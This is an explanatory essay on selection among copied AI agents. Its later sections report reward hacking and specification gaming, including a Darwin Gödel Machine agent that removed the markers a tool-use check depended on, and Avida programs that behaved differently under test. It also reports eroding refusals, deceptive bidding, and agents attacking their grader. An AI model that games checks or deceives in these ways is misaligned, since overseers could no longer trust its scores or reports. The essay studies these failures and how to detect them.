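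Population-based training meets all of Lewontin's conditions. The networks differ, the better ones get more copies, and the copies inherit both the settings and the trained weights. It also combines selection with learning, as a company copying its best agents would. However, the researchers used it to find good settings and produce one strong network on tasks they had chosen, and the population had no users.

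Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, apply selection to an agent's harness while the model's weights stay fixed. They started from Monet, Salesforce's own agent. Each cycle of DarwinX has these steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of harness versions. Usually this is the confirmed version whose lineage has the largest total gain, but sometimes the system picks from the wider archive.
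2. A language model proposes a small addition to the harness, aimed at a task that the parent fails or solves unreliably. It can draw on failed runs, on a stronger agent's success, or on differences between the parent's own successes and failures.
3. The new version attempts a set of tasks several times. It qualifies if its total gain is positive and its losses on individual tasks stay below a limit.
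4. A second AI agent reviews the evidence and promotes or rejects the new version. A promoted version must pass further tests, including tasks that its lineage could already solve, before it can become a favoured parent.
5. The archive keeps every version, including the failures. The system sometimes merges versions that solve different tasks, and keeps the result only if it solves everything its parents did.

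The tests are repeated because scores are noisy. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the same coding agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, often as much as a single accepted edit adds. An agent selected on one run would owe a good deal of its lead to luck.

DarwinX improved the agent on four benchmarks, three of which tested it on tasks that had played no part in the selection.

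| Benchmark | Tasks that guided selection | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | The same 89 tasks | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld (command-line work) | 94 other tasks | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity (web applications) | 300 artificial tasks | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Terminal-Bench tasks only | 80.8% (a different harness) | 84.2% |

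The result on web applications is the strongest because it covers 1,260 new tasks. The TerminalWorld gain is only three tasks out of 41 and could easily be chance. An operator should not judge progress by the score used for selection, because on a subset of TerminalWorld's training tasks that score rose from 50.5% to 100%, far more than on the new tasks.

The evolved agent also broke the rules less often, which the raw score did not measure. In the web tests, an audit found that the original agent broke the rules in 293 runs, for example by reading data it was not supposed to see, while the evolved agent did so in 17. Selection had favoured habits such as checking the result against the task's requirements. Zhang and colleagues caution that safeguards in the test environment may have contributed to the improvement.

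They also say they mean "natural selection" literally, because no person picks the winners. Harness versions vary, and the better ones have more descendants, which inherit their text and code. But people wrote the rule for choosing parents, so this is what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario. The experiments test the system as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from having a population. In the web experiment, the system rejected every merge, and the gains came through one short line of descent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system of this kind, rewrites the agent's own code, and a later section discusses its scores.

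### Formal conditions for a population of models

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sets out when a population of models is Darwinian. Successors must inherit much of their parents' structure, such as weights or a training recipe. Lineages must differ in which facts about the world their models can tell apart. People must be more likely to copy, keep or build on models that succeed more in deployment, and that success must depend on the whole model's performance across its tasks.

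Copying the best agents could meet these conditions, and so could keeping them, since the conditions include retention. Dalla Riva treats training within a single run as development, like the growth of one organism, and reserves selection for competition among whole models. This distinction is less clear for the company's agents because their copies inherit what the originals learn on the job.

A second set of conditions determines whether the standard equations of population genetics apply:

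- Each model stays fixed while the operator evaluates it.
- A model's fitness depends on its own performance and not on which other models are common.
- The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness.
- Offspring inherit the parent's distinctions apart from changes with fixed probabilities.
- The next generation depends only on the present one.

The company would break several of these conditions. Its agents learn while it scores them, it copies the top 10% instead of choosing in proportion to fitness, and what an agent learns depends on its assignments. Selection would still occur, but the equations' predictions would be less reliable. The company could meet the first condition by saving each agent's state and testing it on the same tasks as the others, with learning switched off. Dalla Riva expects small laboratory populations to fit the conditions better than commercial models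 do. He regards a shifting environment or a changed objective as a more serious problem than directed improvements, which may only speed up the search.

Dalla Riva also ran selection on very small language models. Each model inherited a training recipe, which set the share of its training text that was program code with intact brackets. Models had more offspring if they predicted correctly bracketed code better than scrambled code. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. No model was explicitly trained on whether brackets balance, so selection changed the recipe through its effect on test performance.

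### Why the answer is a matter of degree

Populations can satisfy Lewontin's conditions to very different degrees. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and arranges these populations from clear to marginal cases. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in a set of reviews with the same title, discuss the dimensions on which the populations differ. Five of those dimensions apply to the company's agents.

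| Dimension | What happens when it is low | The company's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance (H) | Improvements disappear faster than they build up | High when the company copies weights or notes |
| Abundance of variation (V) | Selection has little to choose from | Low after a reset, then rising as agents learn |
| Competition for reproduction (α) | One type's success costs the others little | High if the number of places is fixed at 1,000 |
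| Smoothness of the link between traits and fitness (C) | The population gets stuck because small steps don't help | Unknown, and probably different for notes and weights |
| Dependence of success on the individual's own character (S, unrelated to the selection differential) | Selection works like a lottery | Low if assignments decide the scores |

The table separates copying fidelity from the causes of success, which a single heritability figure combines. When the company copies weights, fidelity is nearly perfect, but the heritability of the score can still be zero if assignments determine success. Dennett points out that most cells in a human body have no chance of contributing to the next generation because of where they are, not because they are worse than the cells that produce eggs and sperm. An agent that gets copied because it works for the company's most generous reviewers likewise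 owes its success to its location.

Competition is the most disputed of the five. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core feature of the clearest cases, but Lewontin's two strains of bacteria evolve without taking anything from each other. The company's agents can be either kind of population, depending on whether each new copy replaces another agent or runs on spare computing power.

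Copying agents that really differ in skill, after fair tests and over many rounds, would be close to a clear case of Darwinian selection. Copying once based on a noisy score, or only shifting work between agents, would be closer to a marginal case. Human culture, where ideas spread through teaching and imitation, raises the same question of degree. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* suggests asking how useful the Darwinian label is, since one can always define it broadly enough to fit. For AI instances, the label is useful wherever it helps predict something, such as the shift in a trait that nobody scored. Such a prediction requires an estimate of heritability.

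No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have measured selection among instances that keep learning while they serve users. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no memory, DarwinX kept the model fixed and selected on benchmarks, and population-based training took place before deployment. Composer learns from live use, but as a single lineage. An operator with separate learning agents could measure this selection by recording which agent each copy came from, assigning tasks at random, and letting part of the population reproduce regardless of score, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their control condition.

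## How fast selection works when instances also learn

Without measurements from live deployments, the best guide to the balance between learning and selection is a mathematical model. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao calculate how many rounds of reproduction a population needs to recover from a change in its environment. They compare selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and selection with both inherited learning and a search for better behaviour. In their main example, selection alone takes more than six times as long as selection with learning. But much of this gap comes from how they set up the example, and the way an operator copies instances differs from selection in the model.

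### Two lineages after a change

The model has two possible actions, and the one that succeeds varies from round to round but is the same for every agent. For example, the company's coding agents could either ask a reviewer before they touch shared code or go ahead without asking, where asking works in some weeks and going ahead works in others. Each agent that took the successful action leaves m successors, and the rest leave none.

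A lineage's inherited behaviour is a number f, the share of its agents that ask. If asking succeeds in a share p of all weeks, the lineage's average growth per week, measured as a natural logarithm, is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage whose agents all ask dies out in the first week that favours going ahead, while a mixed lineage always has survivors. Growth regret is the growth that a lineage gives up by behaving in any other way:

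R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Small errors cause little regret, because halving the distance between f and p cuts the regret to about a quarter. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same measure and notes that a lineage with a regret of 0.01 is about 37% as large as the best possible lineage after 100 rounds.

Lo and Zhao then change the environment permanently, raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 in their example. One agent in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage that already has f = 0.6, and the rest belong to an old lineage with f = 0.4. The old lineage's regret in the new environment, written Δ, is 0.081. This is also the adapted lineage's growth advantage, so the adapted lineage typically gains about 8% on the old one per round.

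### Selection, learning and search compared

Under selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population improves only because the adapted lineage's share grows. In the long run, the population's regret falls at a rate of 2Δ, so each round multiplies it by e^(−2Δ) on average. The rate includes a factor of 2 because regret depends on the square of the remaining error.

With inherited learning, the old lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the new optimum each round. λ depends on both how much the agents learn and how much of that learning their copies keep. After t rounds, (1 − λ)^t of the gap remains, so regret falls at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ).

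With search, the old lineage starts each round by producing n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between 0 and ρ. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before. Search adds 2G to the rate, where G is the average of −log(1 − ρU) and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. The example uses λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and one variant per round.

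| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Rounds until regret falls to 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 |
| Selection, learning and search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.82 | 6.2 |

Adding more variants per round has diminishing returns. Ten variants per round reduce the time to 3.9 rounds, and twenty reduce it only to about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. If a variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, five variants per round use the fewest resources overall in this example.

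Selection alone takes 145 rounds and learning takes 22, even though their long-run rates are fairly close. Most of the difference comes from a delay at the start, when the adapted lineage is so rare that its growth hardly affects the average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It grows roughly as log(1/q)/Δ, where q is the adapted lineage's initial share, and is about 114 rounds here. If the adapted lineage started with 10% of the population, selection alone would take about 60 rounds, while learning would still take about 22.

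Selection can also work quickly when the population starts out varied. Brennan and colleagues consider many lineages whose values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and never change. They prove that selection then moves the population's average f exactly as a statistician with no initial opinion would update an estimate of p. For example, if asking succeeds in six of the first ten weeks, the average moves from 50% to 58%. A company whose agents have spent a month learning different things may be closer to this case than to one with a single rare lineage.

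### Why selection weakens as lineages become alike

Learning is faster than selection in the long run if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

The right-hand side is the fraction by which selection alone typically shrinks the old lineage's share each round once the lineage is rare. This fraction is 7.8% in the example, so learning outpaces selection if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per round.

Learning below this threshold can make recovery slower than no learning. With λ = 0.01, the population needs 223 rounds instead of 145, because the old lineage improves enough to avoid being replaced but takes a long time to reach the optimum. Biologists have found similar effects even where offspring do not inherit what their parents learn. In *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff cite evidence that learning can speed up or slow down evolution, and explain both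 effects by how learning changes the influence of inherited differences on fitness.

When learning is fast, selection soon has little further effect. With λ = 0.1, the adapted lineage's advantage shrinks by about a fifth per round. Its share typically rises from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000, and would stay below half a percent even if every week favoured asking. The population recovers because the old lineage learns, while the adapted lineage remains rare.

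*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes the same asymmetry in human culture. The strength of selection among ideas depends on how much they vary, but people who all modify an idea in the same direction change the culture even if the ideas don't vary. In a simulation in *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020), individuals sometimes copied the best trait of the previous generation, and selection was more effective in larger populations. Copying the best of 1,000 agents should therefore achieve more than copying the best of ten.

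### Learning toward the wrong target

The results so far assume that search and learning move a lineage toward the true optimum. Lo and Zhao also analyse what happens when they move it toward a different point, for example because the evaluator's test leaves out part of what matters. Suppose the right share of agents that ask is still 60%, but learning and search move the old lineage toward 55%. The lineage approaches 55% as fast as it would have approached 60%, so its evaluator sees steady progress, but its true regret stops falling at about 0.005. Adding variants only gets it to the wrong value sooner.

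In the model, selection eventually corrects this mistake, because reproduction still depends on which action really succeeds. The adapted lineage keeps its behaviour at 60% and grows faster than the old one, but its advantage is only 0.005 per round, so it would need roughly 1,800 rounds to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half of the population. If the wrong target were 50%, the advantage would be larger and the same growth would take about 450 rounds.

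An operator can't count on even this slow correction. If the company uses reviewers' approval both to train its agents and to decide which ones to copy, selection also favours whatever reviewers approve of, which reinforces the error. Brennan and colleagues prove a simple version of this for test environments where an automated scorer rewards only finished tasks. In those environments, the lineage that always puts the task before the rules grows fastest, whatever objectives its agents started with.

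Correction also requires a lineage that has kept the right behaviour. In the model, the adapted lineage never learns, so the faulty evaluator cannot lead it astray. In the company, every agent might learn from the same approval ratings, and agents that started at 60% would drift to 55% with the rest. Selection can only correct such an error if the company copies agents by a measure they don't learn from, such as faults that appear months later, and if some agents still behave differently. (The next section looks at cases in which AI systems have exploited the measure itself.)

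### What carries over to a deployment

An operator can select much more strongly than the environment in Lo and Zhao's example, where the better lineage gains 8% per round. In the earlier example of agents that run every test, those with the habit left one and a half times as many successors. At that rate, learning would have to close more than a third of the gap per round to be faster than selection. But agents learn between rounds of copying, and an agent that closes 1% of the gap per day closes 26% in 30 days. A company that copies monthly therefore gives its agents much more time to learn between rounds than one that copies daily. Noisy scores also weaken selection. In the breeder's equation example, copying the top tenth raised the average by only 3.5 points, so learning would have a larger effect if it added more than that between rounds.

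Learning is also more reliable in Lo and Zhao's model than in practice. Every variant and every lesson moves the old lineage toward the target, and the evaluator always identifies the best variant. Real agents sometimes learn things that make them worse, like the incorrect map note that kept Claude from getting past a mountain in Pokémon. Selection can remove such mistakes by copying the best agents and stopping the worst, a benefit it lacks in the model.

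The model has no mutation, so new behaviour arises only through learning and search. If no agent starts out adapted, selection alone cannot help. In a deployment, by contrast, learning keeps producing new differences for selection to act on, some of them unintended.

Selection can fail when the adapted lineage is small. Lo and Zhao treat lineages as large enough to average out individual luck, but in a company with 1,000 agents the adapted lineage might be a single agent. Even if that agent asks with the ideal probability of 60%, it picks the wrong action in 48% of weeks. Under the model's rule, it would then leave no successors and its lineage would end.

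The assumption that all agents face the same conditions in each round is also unrealistic, since different reviewers judge the company's agents. Brennan and colleagues show how this changes the best behaviour. If asking succeeds 80% of the time, the ideal share of agents that ask is 80% when all agents always share the same conditions, 88% when they share them half the time, and 100% when each agent's conditions are independent. This changes Δ, but learning still has the larger effect if it closes more of the gap per round than selection alone would.

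A single permanent change also favours learning, because what agents learn stays useful. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) compared inheritance with and without learned improvements under different kinds of change. Which worked better depended on whether the environments required conflicting behaviour and how well agents could anticipate the next environment. In one of their environments, the direction of the goal reversed every generation, so what a parent had learned about where to go would mislead its offspring.

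Finally, the model has only one behaviour, and learning and selection push it in the same direction except in the wrong-target case. With several linked traits, learning may affect the result of selection as well as its speed. In *How learning can change the course of evolution*, Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019) studied a foraging task with seasonal food supplies and trade-offs between types of food. They found that learning could lead evolution to produce inherited behaviour that differed from what individuals learned.

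### When selection is more than a minor force

Selection probably matters little for skills that all agents practise daily and all reviewers reward in the same way. Because the agents learn toward the same target, the differences between them shrink before copying can have much effect.

But if different agents learn toward different targets, their differences last. For example, the payments and mobile app agents stay different as they keep learning, because their reviewers disagree about explanations. If the company compares both on one score, whichever habit earns more approval has a lasting advantage, so selection does not fade the way it does in the model.

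Frequent changes can also keep selection going. In Lo and Zhao's example, the adapted lineage typically grows by a factor of about 1.5 relative to the old one before learning removes its advantage. If the company's work changed ten times and the same lineage started out ahead each time, its total relative growth would be a factor of about 70. Selection could then favour agents that cope well with unfamiliar work, even though most of the adaptation after each change comes from learning.

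Selection matters most for traits that learning barely changes. An agent might find a password in the code only once every several months, so reviewers rarely get to correct how it handles one. λ is close to zero for this habit, and lineages that differ in it can stay different for many rounds. Copying the high scorers then spreads whatever habit they happen to have.

Selection works faster when a trait is more strongly associated with being copied. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes a companion model without learning, in which weak selection is slow. The model follows AI systems that benefit people but reproduce less as a result, after people have stopped restricting which systems may multiply. Across three simulated cases, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 rounds to come close to its new long-run mix. At one round a week, 600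 rounds would take more than eleven years.

An operator who copies the top-scoring tenth of instances could change an unscored trait much sooner. By the earlier calculation, a trait modestly correlated with the score could shift by more than one standard deviation in five rounds, which would take just over a month if copying is weekly.

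## Traits that raise the score without doing the job

A trait spreads faster still if it produces high scores instead of just accompanying them. A coding agent can get more of its changes accepted by writing better code, but also by picking easy tasks, overstating how well it has tested its work, or weakening a test until it passes. If copies inherit these habits, an operator who copies the highest scorers spreads all of them. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for earning a high score without doing the intended job. An agent can do this without intending to or knowing that it is being scored.

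### How much of an improvement is real

A small extension of the breeder's equation shows how selection divides its effect. Suppose that an agent's score is the sum of skill, gaming and luck, that these vary independently, and that copies inherit the skill and the gaming but not the luck. Copying the best agents then raises each inherited part by

i × V / σ,

where i is the selection intensity, V is the variance of that part among the agents, and σ is the standard deviation of the score. When the company copies its top tenth, i is 1.755. With the earlier numbers, σ is 10 points and inherited differences make up 20 of the 100 units of variance. If skill accounts for 15 of those 20 units and gaming for 5, one round raises the average score by 3.5 points, of which 2.6 are skill and 0.9 are gaming.

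Averaging each agent's score over five rounds would increase the gain to 5.9 points, but a quarter of that gain would still come from gaming, because averaging only removes luck. The fraction could grow over time, because once most agents are nearly as skilled as they can be, they differ less in skill and more of the remaining variance comes from gaming.

The same arithmetic works against restraints that slow an agent down. An agent that runs a slow security check, or asks before it touches shared code, finishes fewer tasks. If the score doesn't count what the restraint prevents, agents without it score higher and leave more copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues, but does not show experimentally, that competition between agents will erode safety checks in this way and that tests of individual agents will miss it. For example, suppose an agent passes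 a safety test if it skips no more than 5% of its checks, and the company's agents skip 2% on average. Selection for speed could move the average close to 5% while every agent still passes.

In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, writing out one's working was costly in the market that charged for tokens. By the final rounds, some of the inherited prompts in that market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

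### Programs that behaved differently under test

Researchers in digital evolution, who breed computer programs and simulated creatures, have run into this problem for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. One comes from Charles Ofria's work with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

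Ofria was studying how programs in Avida cope with high mutation rates. These programs run faster, and therefore copy themselves faster, if they perform certain tasks. Ofria wanted to hold this advantage constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

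The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some programs now performed the useful tasks only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing, and those that passed could then copy faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

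These programs had no model of the test and no goals. The test removed the fast copiers it could detect, so the remaining fast copiers were those it could not detect.

GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it and scoring each one by the tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as ordered. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every variant perfect marks, which made the whole population's scores meaningless.

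Lehman and colleagues chose the accounts from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often gaming occurs. They do say that a mismatch between the intended and the actual criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. They also note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result, so a search may find the loophole first.

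### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language-model agents can game a score with far more elaborate changes than random mutation produces. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code while the underlying language model stays fixed. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes an improvement and implements it. The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

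After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to guide selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the apparent gain on Polyglot was therefore due to luck or specific to those 50 tasks.

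Most of the improvement was real, however. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent, although it had no earlier exposure to those tasks. The agent selected on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20%. The archive also mattered. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a variant that always built on the latest agent did worse.

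Zhang and colleagues then used the system on a different problem, invented tool use. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using any tool, for example inventing a report that all tests had passed. The agents' code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran, so the same markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn up to two points on each, the first for not inventing any tool use and the second for using tools throughout.

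In 150 iterations, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 by detecting invented tool calls and removing them. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers the check relied on. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

It isn't clear that the agent was trying to defeat the check. It had been told not to change the markers, but it couldn't see the checking code, and its comments describe the edit as a switch to a more structured record. The motive makes no difference to selection, because a rule that favors parents with higher scores will favor this agent over the one that scored 1.67 honestly, unless a person or another system intervenes. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see the checking code, but they give no rates.

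### A simulation of imperfect tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studies what happens when a test can't distinguish good traits from harmful ones. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a signal (its effect on the test score) and a true value (its effect on the world). Each test question activates a random few of the beliefs, and a model's score is the average signal of the activated beliefs. Higher-scoring models are more likely to become parents, and in the basic version their offspring are exact copies. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

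In one set of runs, beliefs came from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 for both signal and value, neutral beliefs averaged 0.2 for signal and 0.1 for value, and deceptive beliefs averaged 0.7 for signal but −0.7 for value. When 10% of the initial beliefs were deceptive, their final share was 31.8% (with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs), which looks like a tripling.

Most of the apparent rise from 10% to 31.8% comes from comparing two different quantities. The 10% is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% is the share with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster they came from. Many neutral beliefs qualify because their average value is barely above zero. Between 23% and 26% of all beliefs count as deceptive at the start if each of the other two clusters supplies 45% of beliefs, and if signal and value vary independently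 within each cluster with standard deviations anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The increase to explain is then six to nine percentage points instead of 22.

The loss of neutral beliefs can't explain a tripling either. The test doesn't favour the deceptive cluster over the benign one, since both have the same average signal. If 10% of beliefs are deceptive, 45% benign and 45% neutral, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to 10/55, or 18%.

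In Eicher's simpler, single-cluster runs, a quarter of all beliefs start out deceptive by Eicher's formula when signal and value are unrelated, and 34.7% are deceptive at the end. When signal and value are perfectly correlated, the starting and final shares are both zero. In both sets of runs, deceptive beliefs gain by replacing beliefs that do badly on the test, not by beating useful ones. The simulation therefore leaves out a possibility that Lehman and colleagues emphasise, that gaming the test is often easier than doing the job. Where it is easier, gaming could displace useful traits as well.

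Improving the tests had mixed results. Replacing weak questions with ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's average true value by 0.06. Making the signal track true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores, and the gain in true value was not quite statistically significant. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.12, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Mutation probably helped because without it selection can only choose among the sets of beliefs that the first models held.

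### When selection preserves a rule

Brennan and colleagues analyse whether agents will keep a rule if breaking it sometimes means they have fewer copies. They use the same kind of two-action model as Lo and Zhao, in which only agents that took the rewarded action leave copies. Here, agents choose between completing a task and following a rule that stands in the way.

The lineage that always puts the task first wins in test environments that reward only finished tasks, but it disappears in the first round of deployment that rewards following the rule. Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with 144 situations that vary in the task's value and the rule's importance. People never reward breaking the rule in 60 of these situations, and sometimes reward it in the other 84. This lineage lasts 1.6 rounds on average.

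A lineage again grows fastest when it behaves in each way as often as that behaviour is rewarded. If people never reward breaking a rule, the fastest-growing lineage always keeps it. But if the company's reviewers rarely check, and so reward rule-keeping in only 2% of rounds, the fastest-growing lineage keeps the rule only 2% of the time. How much the company cares about the rule matters only if it changes what gets rewarded.

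A fixed penalty for breaking the rule does not solve the problem. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights will almost always break the rule if the task is valuable enough. Even with the best possible weights, a lineage of such agents loses 0.074 in growth per round in the 144 situations. A lineage that learns from experience how often people reward each action loses only 0.005 after 20,000 rounds, and raising the value of a task doesn't change its behaviour.

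Such a lineage can lose what it has learned, though. Suppose it starts out neutral and meets the same situation 100 times, and people reward following the rule every time. By the model's formula, it then breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it moves to a test environment that rewards only the task, that rate rises to 10% after only about ten exposures and to 50% after 100.

Brennan and colleagues relate their model to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through a shared channel, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems. Investigators found that much of the activity concerned the system that graded the agents. Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident does not show how the agents acquired their behaviour, so it isn't evidence of selection among instances.

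### Safety losses from learning and from selection

Many experiments since 2025 have found that agents become less safe as they improve themselves. These experiments are often described as "evolution", but most involve a single agent that learns.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these experiments. In one test, a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repairs and kept notes on successful strategies. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before the repairs to 54.4% with the notes. In another test, a simulated customer service agent behaved stably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. Nobody copied or removed agents in either test, so both effects come from learning rather than selection.

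A third test, by Shao and colleagues, did involve selection. They used AFlow, a program that tries out different workflows for an agent and builds on those that score best, here on ordinary programming tasks. After 20 rounds, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. Nothing in the winning workflow looked dangerous. It generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. Random changes to a simple workflow might also have reduced refusals, and the test had no comparison in which AFlow chose workflows at random, so one can't tell how much of the drop selection caused.

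Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents bid against each other for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions. When deception was allowed, one model's share of wins rose from 12% to 56% after it rewrote its instructions, and its bids became more deceptive. But the agents rewrote their instructions after a single session, which is learning by reflection rather than selection. Deception was also common from the start. Even without permission to deceive, every model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-round bids.

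| Experiment | What changed | Result | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, notes | Strategies recorded over three rounds | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | Learning |
| Shao and colleagues, workflows | Workflow chosen by coding score | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Selection, without a control |
| Ying and colleagues | Instructions rewritten after one session | More wins and more deception | Learning |
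| Pilgrim and colleagues, charge per token | Prompts inherited from profitable agents | Correct answers fell from 37% to 10% | Selection, with a control |

Other results fit the same pattern. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified themselves completed more tasks than unmodified agents (47.2% against 35.7%) but had more safety failures. The benchmark searches for tasks that provoke failures, so its failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Storing examples of refusals helped, but made the agents refuse too often. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also studied how rule-breaking spreads when agents imitate others that benefited from it, which resembles selection among behaviours more than selection among agents.

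Evidence that learning can erode safety is therefore much stronger than evidence that selection among instances does. The two can still reinforce each other, as when a company copies the agent with the happiest users and that agent also has the weakest refusals. Selection could instead undo the damage if the score rewarded refusing harmful requests. DarwinX, described earlier, shows that rule-breaking can fall during selection.

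### What selecting against gaming requires

Operators can reply that they will stop copying agents that game the score. Breeders do the same when a prized trait turns out to have bad side effects. The record in digital evolution is also encouraging. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to programs that really worked.

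Fixing the problem often took more than one attempt, as in Ofria's experiment. In another account, Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground instead, and some evolved into long poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. The scores looked excellent, and Krcah discovered the problem only by watching the creatures.

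The operator therefore needs a way to judge the work besides the score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a routine for AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and builds on the better ones. The team ran a small search, checked the results using measures that had not guided it, fixed the set-up and then ran a larger search. But hidden tests may not be enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting gaming by coding agents and found that a language model reading the code worked very well in clear cases, while hidden tests added little.

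Operators can also close loopholes in advance. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that gaming was more frequent and subtler when a language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only marked parts. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that gaming remained common even after an AI critic had checked each experiment for known loopholes. For example, one program redefined what the length of a list meant.

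Detection must also be frequent enough to outweigh the advantage of gaming. If agents that game the score leave 1.5 times as many successors as honest ones, and the company removes those it detects before copying the rest, it has to detect more than a third of them in every round to make gaming less common. If it detects only a quarter, gaming agents still gain about 12% on honest ones each round. The gaming agents that remain will tend to be the ones its method misses, so a fixed method will probably become less effective over time. An operator can slow this down by varying the checks and by auditing agents during real work as well as in tests.

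Finally, the operator has to act on what it finds before the gaming agents take over. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search useless. In the system it describes, a separate agent reads the code of each high-scoring program and bars any it suspects of cheating from becoming parents.

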